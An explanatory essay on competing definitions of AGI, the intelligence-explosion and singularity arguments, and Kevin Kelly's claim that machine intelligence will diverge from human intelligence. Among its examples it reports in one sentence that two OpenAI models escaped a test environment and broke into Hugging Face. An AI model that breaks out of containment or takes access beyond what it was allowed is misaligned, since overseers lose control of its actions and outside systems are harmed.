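# Whether AI will lead to general intelligence and a singularity, or diverge from human intelligence

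## What do "AGI", "singularity" and "divergence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike AI that does one thing, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Many researchers and company leaders expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. Some expect this to happen abruptly, because AI that could do AI research would speed up its own development. They call the resulting break in human history the singularity.

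Other writers agree that AI will keep improving but reject this picture. They make the divergence argument, which is that machine intelligence will develop differently from human intelligence and therefore will not become AGI or replace people.

The strongest systems of late 2026 already do a good deal of skilled work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that it operates ordinary software directly, can lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return, and helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI also rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance.

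### Definitions of AGI

Is Astra an AGI? That depends on the definition, and the ones in use measure quite different things.

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). This definition is economic, so it doesn't matter how the machine does the work. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly sets a cruder economic threshold of $100 billion in profit. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that this threshold separates the term from any claim about ability. They are right, since a company could earn that much from a narrow product, or fail to earn it from a general one because competitors sold the same thing for less.

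A cognitive definition compares the machine with a person instead of with the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test scores, and gives each ability ten points. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and speed, with separate entries for working memory, for storing long-term memories and for retrieving them. A system that scores all hundred points is an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when its abilities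 are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. The paper describes its target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The two standards are far apart, since no well-educated adult could do most of the jobs in an economy.

According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, their creator François Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Having many skills is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, because a system's developers may have built them in. An AGI would be a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize also uses a rougher criterion, which appears in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*: AGI has arrived when nobody can come up with a problem that humans can solve and AI cannot.

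The main evidence so far that Astra meets the economic definition of AGI is testimony. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) ties the claim to the charter's wording, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company is not officially calling the model AGI. OpenAI's demonstration video showed Astra formatting a contract and booking a tennis court, which doesn't establish that it outperforms people at most paid work. Read literally, the charter's phrase also covers jobs such as nursing and plumbing, which a system that acts only through software can't do.

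Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the cognitive definition, have published scores only up to GPT-5. Long-term memory is the ability to watch in later models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, point out that the network inside a model is frozen while the model is in use, so it learns nothing lasting from what it does. Astra can write notes and consult them later. Whether such a system could ever reach a score of 100 depends largely on whether notes outside the network count as memory.

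The learning-based definition has the best measurements. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, where players must discover by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard set-up that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a second set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for a human baseline, and in the second set-up Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

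ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although this looks very like learning as efficiently as a human, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also expects an AGI to solve them under the standard set-up. The test no longer separates the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 put GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6, scored 7.78%.

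Two distinctions help with all of these definitions. The first is between how general a system is and how good it is. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The second is between *human-level* and *human-like*. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call these logically independent, because a machine may think as well as people do by different means, or work as people do and still think badly.

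### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The argument that connects AGI to superintelligence dates from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

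Better machines follow almost certainly from the definition, but an explosion requires a further premise, that improvement does not become so much harder with each generation that the gains dwindle. Whether that premise holds depends on rates of growth, which a definition can't settle. Good's argument also assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, so it can't tell us when or whether one will exist. Good wrongly guessed that one would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century.

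*Recursive self-improvement* is the current term for the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The loop can be partial. OpenAI described Astra as its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training, though people still planned and paid for the training. An intelligence explosion is the accelerating growth in ability that a strong enough loop would cause. People in the field call the moment when AI begins to improve itself "takeoff", and they argue about whether it will be slow or fast (Fortune, 2025).

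The term "singularity" has a separate origin. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the remark and observes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil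 later popularised the term and predicted human-level AI by about 2029 and a merger of people with machines around 2045.

All of this uses "singularity" in the historical sense of a break in human affairs. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Fast growth need not produce one. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite at every date, whereas 1/(10 − *t*) has no finite value when *t* reaches 10. Vinge's "exponential runaway" is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense. A historical break does not require infinite growth either, because a large but finite change could overturn human institutions just as thoroughly. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer whose essay is the best-known statement of the divergence argument, appears to accept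 this point in a reply on his newsletter. He writes that the older singularity was a phase transition, a change of state like crossing a black hole's horizon, and that people, including him, later conflated it with an intelligence explosion.

### Claims that it has already happened

In February 2026 four academics declared that AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or superintelligence, because no individual person meets those requirements, and they don't require the system to follow the human model. Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals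 and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. Tim Maudlin objected that right answers alone can't establish intelligence, since a large enough look-up table could produce them all without being intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question itself is flawed because it shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Maudlin's point is a serious one about what counts as intelligence, but it has less bearing on how machines will affect the world, since a look-up table that answered every question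 as well as an expert would also put experts out of work.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Reporters interpreted his claim differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the singularity to mean AI that surpasses humans, while Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean AI that can improve itself. Altman's own essay of June 2025, "The Gentle Singularity", describes a gradual change during which daily life still seems normal. That description is so loose that almost any new ability would count as confirmation, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

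Riemer and Peter hold Altman to Vinge's stricter sense and find that today's systems don't meet it, because the models cannot rewrite their own networks while running and people still start every process that improves them. They add that machine intelligence has not surpassed ours either, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". The continuing role of people is a stronger objection than the frozen networks. Good's argument is about a machine that designs other machines, so a succession of frozen models, each helping to build the next, would satisfy it. If humans and machines share no common scale, it is meaningless to say either that AI has surpassed us or that it has not.

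Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and call the term itself "a vague signifier" that helps executives raise money and escape accountability. They collect conflicting definitions, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has admitted to having no one-sentence definition. This is good evidence that the word has no settled meaning, but it cannot rule out a system meeting a fixed definition, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues set out later that year.

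Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Chen and colleagues say that a system can learn slowly and still have general intelligence, just as a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year. ARC Prize holds that efficient learning is what makes a system general. The two camps could agree on every published test score and still disagree about whether AGI exists. But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Evidence about what Astra can do could support or refute that claim.

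### Four claims inside the divergence argument

People who argue for divergence often treat four claims as one: that AI will not be general, that it will not grow explosively, that its strengths and weaknesses will differ from ours, and that it will not replace people. Any one of these could be true even if the others were false.

A machine may take over a person's job without being general, improving itself or resembling a human. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did long calculations by hand. The electronic machines that took over the work had none of these three properties, but the occupation still disappeared.

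An AI can also be general without being humanlike. Chen and colleagues regard present models as both alien and general. On a smaller scale, Astra beat most human players at unfamiliar games while recording them in an algebraic shorthand it invented as it played, unlike how people usually play. Conversely, an artificial mind that worked just like a three-year-old's would be very humanlike but fall well short of AGI.

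Explosive growth might not require generality. A system that excelled at AI research but was useless at law, conversation and cooking could still drive the self-improvement loop that Good described. A machine could also match a well-educated adult in all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list without causing an explosion, because most well-educated adults cannot design a better AI model. Thousands of fast copies of that machine might get further, though.

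Finally, people may keep their roles for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. A legislature could reserve jury service for humans even if machines had general, humanlike intelligence that was growing explosively.

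## How does the argument that machines will diverge from humans run?

Kevin Kelly gave the divergence argument its popular form. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he wrote that human thinking is "only one species of thinking" and that the most important machines would be those that think what people can't. In April 2017 he developed this into an argument against superhuman AI in the online magazine Backchannel. The essay is also on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

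Kelly picks out five assumptions behind the fear that machines will take over, and answers each with what he calls a heresy. As premises, the heresies are:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either.
3. The material a mind runs on shapes how it thinks, and cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
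4. No dimension of intelligence is unlimited.
5. Thinking is only one of the things that progress requires.

He concludes that AI will most likely become many hundreds of new kinds of mind. He expects most to be unlike ours, none to be general-purpose, and none to solve the world's major problems instantly. He considers a singularity "highly unlikely" but not impossible, and says that he could be wrong.

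### The support for each premise

The evidence that intelligence has many dimensions comes mostly from animals. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but squirrels are bad at most things people do well. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly adds an analogy with the tree of species. The biologist David Hillis draws evolution as a disc, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim, rather than as the ladder with humans at the top that people once pictured. Bacteria have as long a record of successful reproduction as humans, so neither is "more evolved". But the disc shows ancestry, and equally evolved species can still differ in ability, since humans can build bridges and cockroaches can't. Kelly also gives no separate argument for the second half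 of the premise, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because he treats it as following from the first half.

Premise 2 rests on the engineering maxim that no design can be the best in every respect, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Kelly compares such a machine to a Swiss army knife. The maxim is sensible for designs with a fixed limit on weight or money, and some people cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about learning, to support a similar rule about minds. Kelly doesn't measure how much performance a machine loses by being general. A general machine could be worse than the best specialised machine at every task and still be better than people at all of them. It can also pass work to specialised machines, as a person does with a calculator.

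The third premise starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which says that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time. Kelly is right that real machines have neither, so two very different machines may perform the same computation at very different speeds. He then asserts that only something very like living brain tissue could think in a very human way, and that growing such tissue would hardly be worth the expense when people can make a human in nine months. No experiment supports this prediction. If it's true, silicon minds will be unlike ours, but they needn't be weaker, since silicon can also be faster, as it is at arithmetic.

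Kelly supports premise 4 with an analogy to physics. Temperature and speed have limits, and so, he says, do space and time (cosmologists have not settled whether space is finite). He infers that intelligence is finite too, and asks why the limit couldn't be at the human level or just above it. It is plausible that a limit exists, but placing it near the human level conflicts with his own examples, because calculators and search engines surpassed people long ago on the dimensions where they work. He also denied that AI was improving exponentially, a claim that has to be tested by measurement rather than analogy.

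The fifth premise has the best support. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Experiments on living cells take days, months or years no matter how clever the experimenter is, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they have to leave something out to run faster than the real thing. Kelly applies the same point to AI research, where inventing a better mind takes data and trial and error as well as thought. These limits affect how fast a superhuman AI could change the world, but they don't suggest that such an AI can't exist, and Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

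Two more analogies give the essay much of its appeal. Birds inspired the inventors of aircraft, but flight with propellers and a fixed wing exists nowhere in nature, and Kelly expects artificial thinking to be alien in the same way. Aircraft also fly faster and carry more than any bird, though, which weakens the analogy as support for moving from "different" to "not superior". Kelly also suggests that an intelligence explosion would be more like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms a little over 500 million years ago, than a nuclear one. It would produce many different kinds of mind instead of one kind that keeps getting more intelligent.

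This restates the conclusion vividly but doesn't support it, because a burst of variety may include some minds that outdo people at everything. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one like a human mind but faster. It also includes one that could start Good's intelligence explosion, because it can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

### What Kelly has written since

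Kelly wrote The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) in November 2024 and posted it the following August. He repeats that no species of AI will think like a human, and that this is their chief benefit. He also insists on speaking of AIs in the plural. Nobody regulates or finances "the Machine", because aeroplanes and toasters need different treatment, and he thinks the same is true of AIs. He expects commercial products to combine dozens of types of artificial thinking, and organisations to need five to ten years to absorb even the AI that already existed when he wrote.

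In The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), Kelly compares intelligence to water, which people thought was an element until they learned to split it. He argues that intelligence is probably also a compound, made of dozens or perhaps hundreds of simpler abilities. He asked ChatGPT to help him make a table of these abilities, and it suggested 49. A chatbot's list is poor evidence that thought has 49 elements, and no evidence that they vary independently. Kelly calls the table a prototype and expects every current theory of intelligence, including his own, to turn out "profoundly wrong".

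In 2026 he concedes some points to the other side. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* he says that the book-learning of large language models already greatly exceeds that of humans, but that they still need a sure grasp of the physical world and the ability to keep learning "before they can actually replace humans". This suggests that AI could replace humans once it gains those two abilities, whereas in 2017 he had written that no one entity would surpass people at everything they do. The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?* traces the models' intelligence to the thinking that people put into their writing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no AI will think like a human.

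Kelly has also dropped his prediction that no AI would be general-purpose. In posts from the autumn of 2026 on The Technium, he describes the leading models as "generalists" and imagines general-purpose AIs running the back offices of corporations. He still thinks a swarm of interacting AIs is more likely than one huge AI. In July, in a note relayed by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, he recommended an article about the roboticist Hans Moravec and called Moravec's old prediction of AGI in 2028 "correct". The note is weak evidence because it is one line about a date that hasn't arrived, but a reader of the 2017 essay wouldn't expect it.

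### The space of possible minds

Kelly describes human intelligence as a tiny spot at the edge of a galaxy of possible minds. Sloman (1984) gave an earlier academic version of this idea in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He argued that having a mind is not all-or-nothing, and proposed exploring the variety of mental skills, and of the software-like designs behind them, in animals and machines. Mind Matters' *AI expert* quotes his conclusion that no single major boundary separates things with minds from things without.

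In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) credits Sloman with the title phrase. The space contains the minds that evolved on Earth, those that could have evolved but didn't, extraterrestrial minds and every kind of AI that people might build. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and proves on that basis that there are infinitely many. The size of this space is a good reason to expect most minds to be unlike ours, but if anything, it makes it more likely that some of them surpass us.

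Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics who also worked at the AI company DeepMind, doesn't share Kelly's doubts about generality. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, calls generality the key to it, and thinks it can almost be put into mathematics. He also gives an example of a machine that learned differently from humans but still performed well. In his laboratory he ran DeepMind's program for learning Atari games, and watched its gunship in Space Invaders flicker about uselessly for hours. The program seemed to have no notion of objects or rules, which a human player picks up at once. Eventually it became very good, and reached human level or better in many of the games.

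### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Under this definition, Kelly's claim that no mind is general becomes the milder claim that every mind is general to some degree and narrow in some ways.

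An intelligence is *familiar* to the degree that it thinks as people do, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity (acting like us) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). A chatbot that passes for a person in conversation may be outwardly familiar but inwardly very strange. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but both are animals that must find food and mates. AI has no such history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it the strangest intelligence that people have met.

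They mainly object to ranking minds on a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They say the human mark on this line keeps moving, since mastery of chess stopped counting as a sign of general intelligence once machines achieved it. The mark is also vague, because equally reasonable ways of weighting abilities will give very different scores. And it favours our own species, since nobody rates humans as less intelligent for being unable to sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

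These complaints rest on a doubt that general intelligence exists as a single thing that can be measured. Seeing, grasping an object and solving a verbal puzzle all require intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to think that these abilities have a common source. They draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that humans have several separate intelligences. This is the weakest part of their case about people, because human scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Their warning about machines is sounder, because an IQ test may indicate wider abilities in people but not in a language model.

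This version of the argument also answers an objection from sceptics, who have long cited image classifiers' absurd mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, as proof that the machines understand nothing. If abilities don't lie on a single scale, one such mistake shows only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, which is why optical illusions work.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account of the mixture of brilliance and incompetence builds on the work of the philosopher Schneider (2024), who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. They can draft a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invent facts and flatter their users in ways that most people don't. Schneider contrasts them with "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks can't be told apart from a normal human's. Strict AGI may never exist, because developers would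 have to weaken their products' superhuman skills to build it, and they have no reason to do so.

This seems to support Kelly only in part, because Schneider adds that a savant system could become superintelligent without ever having been a strict AGI. People who wait for a humanlike machine as the warning sign could therefore miss the arrival of superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more doubtful about superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, though they infer this from the difference in design and haven't measured it. A different design is a good reason to expect different mistakes but a weaker reason to expect human advantages to last, since developers can find the tasks where people still do better and train their systems on them.

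### Many services, or agency without intelligence

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a different argument for expecting many AIs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, with limited time and computing power. One of these services would be to develop new ones. The collection could then do whatever a general agent could, although no single system would pursue broad goals of its own.

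Drexler denies that advanced AI must take the form of one agent. He allows that the services could have superhuman ability in every field and that automated research could accelerate progress. A person dealing with such a collection of services would find it better than people at everything, and might not care that it had no single mind. Present systems fit his picture only in part. Companies combine models with other tools, but a single model as versatile as Astra looks more like the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

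In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. One of his standard examples is the dishwasher, which cleans plates without doing anything like what a person does at a sink. It works because engineers designed a closed box to fit what it can do. Floridi thinks much of AI's success likewise comes from people rearranging the world to suit the machines.

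If Floridi is right, "intelligence" is the wrong word for what these systems have, but that doesn't put any task out of their reach. An agent with no intelligence could still meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. His point about surroundings is more relevant to ability, because it implies that machines will struggle wherever nobody has adapted the surroundings to them. That implication can be tested, unlike his claim about the word.

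### The orthogonality thesis is about goals

People who call machine intelligence "orthogonal" to ours may seem to be drawing on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom was answering the hope that a machine would come to share human values simply by being intelligent enough.

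Bostrom's thesis is about a mind's goals, which he says can vary freely at any level of ability. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the divergence argument, which is that ability can take many forms. Either claim could be true without the other. A machine could have exactly human abilities and a bizarre goal, or a bizarre mix of abilities and the same goals as its owner.

Borrowing the word "orthogonal" therefore doesn't support the divergence argument, and it creates two problems. First, Bostrom treats intelligence as having levels, which Kelly rejects, and he uses his orthogonality thesis to explain why superintelligence could be dangerous, not why it won't arrive. Second, two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change your position along the other. If machine ability were orthogonal to human ability in this sense, progress in AI wouldn't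 make machines better at anything people do, but machines have been getting better at writing, calculating and programming for years.

### From "many dimensions" to "no superhuman AI"

The argument now depends on the step from premise 1 to the conclusion. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), grants all five of his heresies but observes that superintelligence could still exist, because a machine only has to outperform us and doesn't need to be humanlike or unlimited to do so.

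CITP's reply gives an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with both accuracy and power, so skill at the position has many dimensions. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is still far better at it than the reply's author, because they are better at each component. Mathematicians call this dominance. One profile dominates another if it is higher on every dimension, so the two can be ranked without adding the dimensions together.

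As an example, suppose that three abilities matter, each scored out of 100, and that we compare a person with three imaginary machines.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts for 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Machine A | 95 | 95 | 20 | 70 | 35 |
| Machine B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine C | 85 | 55 | 55 | 65 | 58 |

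Machine A is a savant. It scores higher than the person when all abilities are weighted equally, but much lower when planning counts for 80%. In this case Kelly and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody can say whether A is smarter than the person without first choosing the weights.

Machines B and C beat the person on all three abilities, so they come out ahead whatever the weights. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights, because C leads with equal weights and B leads when planning dominates. So two of the machines are smarter than the person even though there is no single scale of intelligence in this example. C is far above the person in mathematics and only a little above in the other two abilities, so a machine can be jagged and unlike us and still be superior.

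Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the usual one, already has this form, since it compares minds domain by domain and doesn't require a single number. So the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is false in general, although it is true for machines like A.

A reader who commented on the Princeton reply fairly objected that people can list and measure the component skills of a centre fielder, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. This makes it hard to confirm that a machine surpasses us in every respect, though a machine could still do so. For most practical purposes, the abilities that matter are the ones people already use and care about.

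Kelly's argument is easier to defend if he says that dominance is unlikely rather than "meaningless". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is real evidence, but it may not apply to software, because one language model can switch from tax law to programming when its instructions change, whereas a forklift can't turn into a lathe.

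Arithmetic also seems to support his argument, because the more dimensions intelligence has, the less likely a machine is to surpass people on all of them. If a machine had a 90% chance of surpassing people on each of the 49 elements in his table, independently of the rest, its chance of surpassing them on all 49 would be 0.9^49, or about 0.6%. With only three elements, it would be 73%.

Bostrom's definition, though, requires a machine to surpass people in virtually all domains rather than every one, and on the same assumptions the machine would surpass them on 44 of the 49 on average. The 0.6% figure also assumes that the abilities are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of surpassing people on all 49 would be 90%, the same as for one. We can conclude very little from the number of dimensions until someone measures how strongly the abilities of AI systems are correlated.

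## Is a general machine intelligence possible, and is the idea coherent?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Kelly that no mind is general-purpose. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in late 2025 that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because it refers to human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. If he is right, it is confused to ask when machines will become general. Other critics think the question makes sense but believe machines will never become general.

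### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, make the full case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. People usually call human intelligence general either because an educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning a trip, climbing stairs and following an abstract argument, or because humans can train for almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people draw the list of tasks from what humans do and then call humans general for being able to do them.

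They argue instead that evolution made us specialists in surviving in the physical world. That would explain why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program (Moravec's paradox). Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since a programmer can fairly easily write software that beats him. Bats navigate by echo, which we do badly. On this account, we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

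Goldfeder and colleagues require any definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and measurable, and find that none of the well-known ones meets all three requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, the well-educated adult, is inconsistent because such an adult's intelligence isn't general. OpenAI's economic definition isn't measurable because the list of paid tasks keeps growing.

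The complaint about consistency concerns the label. Hendrycks and colleagues' standard is clear enough to produce scores, which would be the same under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that words matter when they set a whole field's goal, because believing that humans are general may lead researchers to copy people when they could aim higher. That is a reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't make the old one meaningless.

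They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They don't define "useful". They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system learns new skills. They note that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they drop the word "general" and don't want human performance as the standard. They expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world behaves, and they doubt that any single architecture will be enough.

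This paper is weak support for an argument against superhuman AI, because its definition describes a machine that could learn to beat people at *any* human task. Such a machine would meet most definitions of AGI and, once it had learned the tasks, would come close to superintelligence. LeCun rejects the term "AGI" and predicts that today's language models won't reach this level, but he doesn't think that human ability is the upper limit of intelligence.

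Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. By "general" he means that the architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, just as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything computable. He thinks brains and large AI models both approximate this. He is more struck that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess than that they play it imperfectly. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, agreed with him.

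Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they doubt brains are roughly Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, finite memory, time and attention mean that we handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Neither side's standard is much use for judging real machines. Hassabis's is too easy to meet in one respect, because a cheap home computer is also Turing-complete apart from its limited memory, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. A brain differs in how much it learns within its limits. The sliver is tiny mainly because almost all possible problems are noise. For example, a rule might turn ten yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer. The facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits. Fewer than 2^500 of those rules have a description shorter than 500 bits in any given language. The rest are essentially long lists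 of arbitrary answers with no pattern to find. Being unable to learn them is hardly a defect, because real subjects such as grammar, weather and disease do have patterns.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same point determines how much weight to give the no-free-lunch theorem, on which Goldfeder and colleagues rely heavily. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. Under it, any two search methods that never look at the same input twice perform equally well on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values.

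The smallest interesting case has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which gives four possible functions. Suppose we want to find an input whose value is 1, and a search method scores 1 if the first input it checks has that value and 0 if it doesn't. There are only two possible methods, checking *a* first or checking *b* first.

| Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Score if *a* first | Score if *b* first | Equal weights | A world that favours *a* |
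| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 10% |

With equal weights, each method succeeds on the first look half the time. After a second look, both methods have checked every point, so they tie on every function. Now suppose the 1 is usually at *a*, as in the last column. Looking at *a* first succeeds 70% + 10% = 80% of the time, and looking at *b* first succeeds 20% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes equal weights.

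Learning works the same way. Suppose a learner sees a 1 at *a* and has to guess the value at *b*. Two functions fit this observation, one with a 0 at *b* and one with a 1. If they are equally likely, guessing the same value again works exactly as well as guessing the opposite, but if nearby things in the world tend to be alike, guessing the same value works better. Researchers call this kind of built-in preference an inductive bias. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits the structure of natural images and makes them easy to train on photographs.

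The theorem rules out a method that beats all others across every conceivable problem, but it allows for one that does well across the problems our world contains, if those problems share enough structure. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets nothing. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, but learning to read helps with law, chemistry and cooking.

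### Universal intelligence

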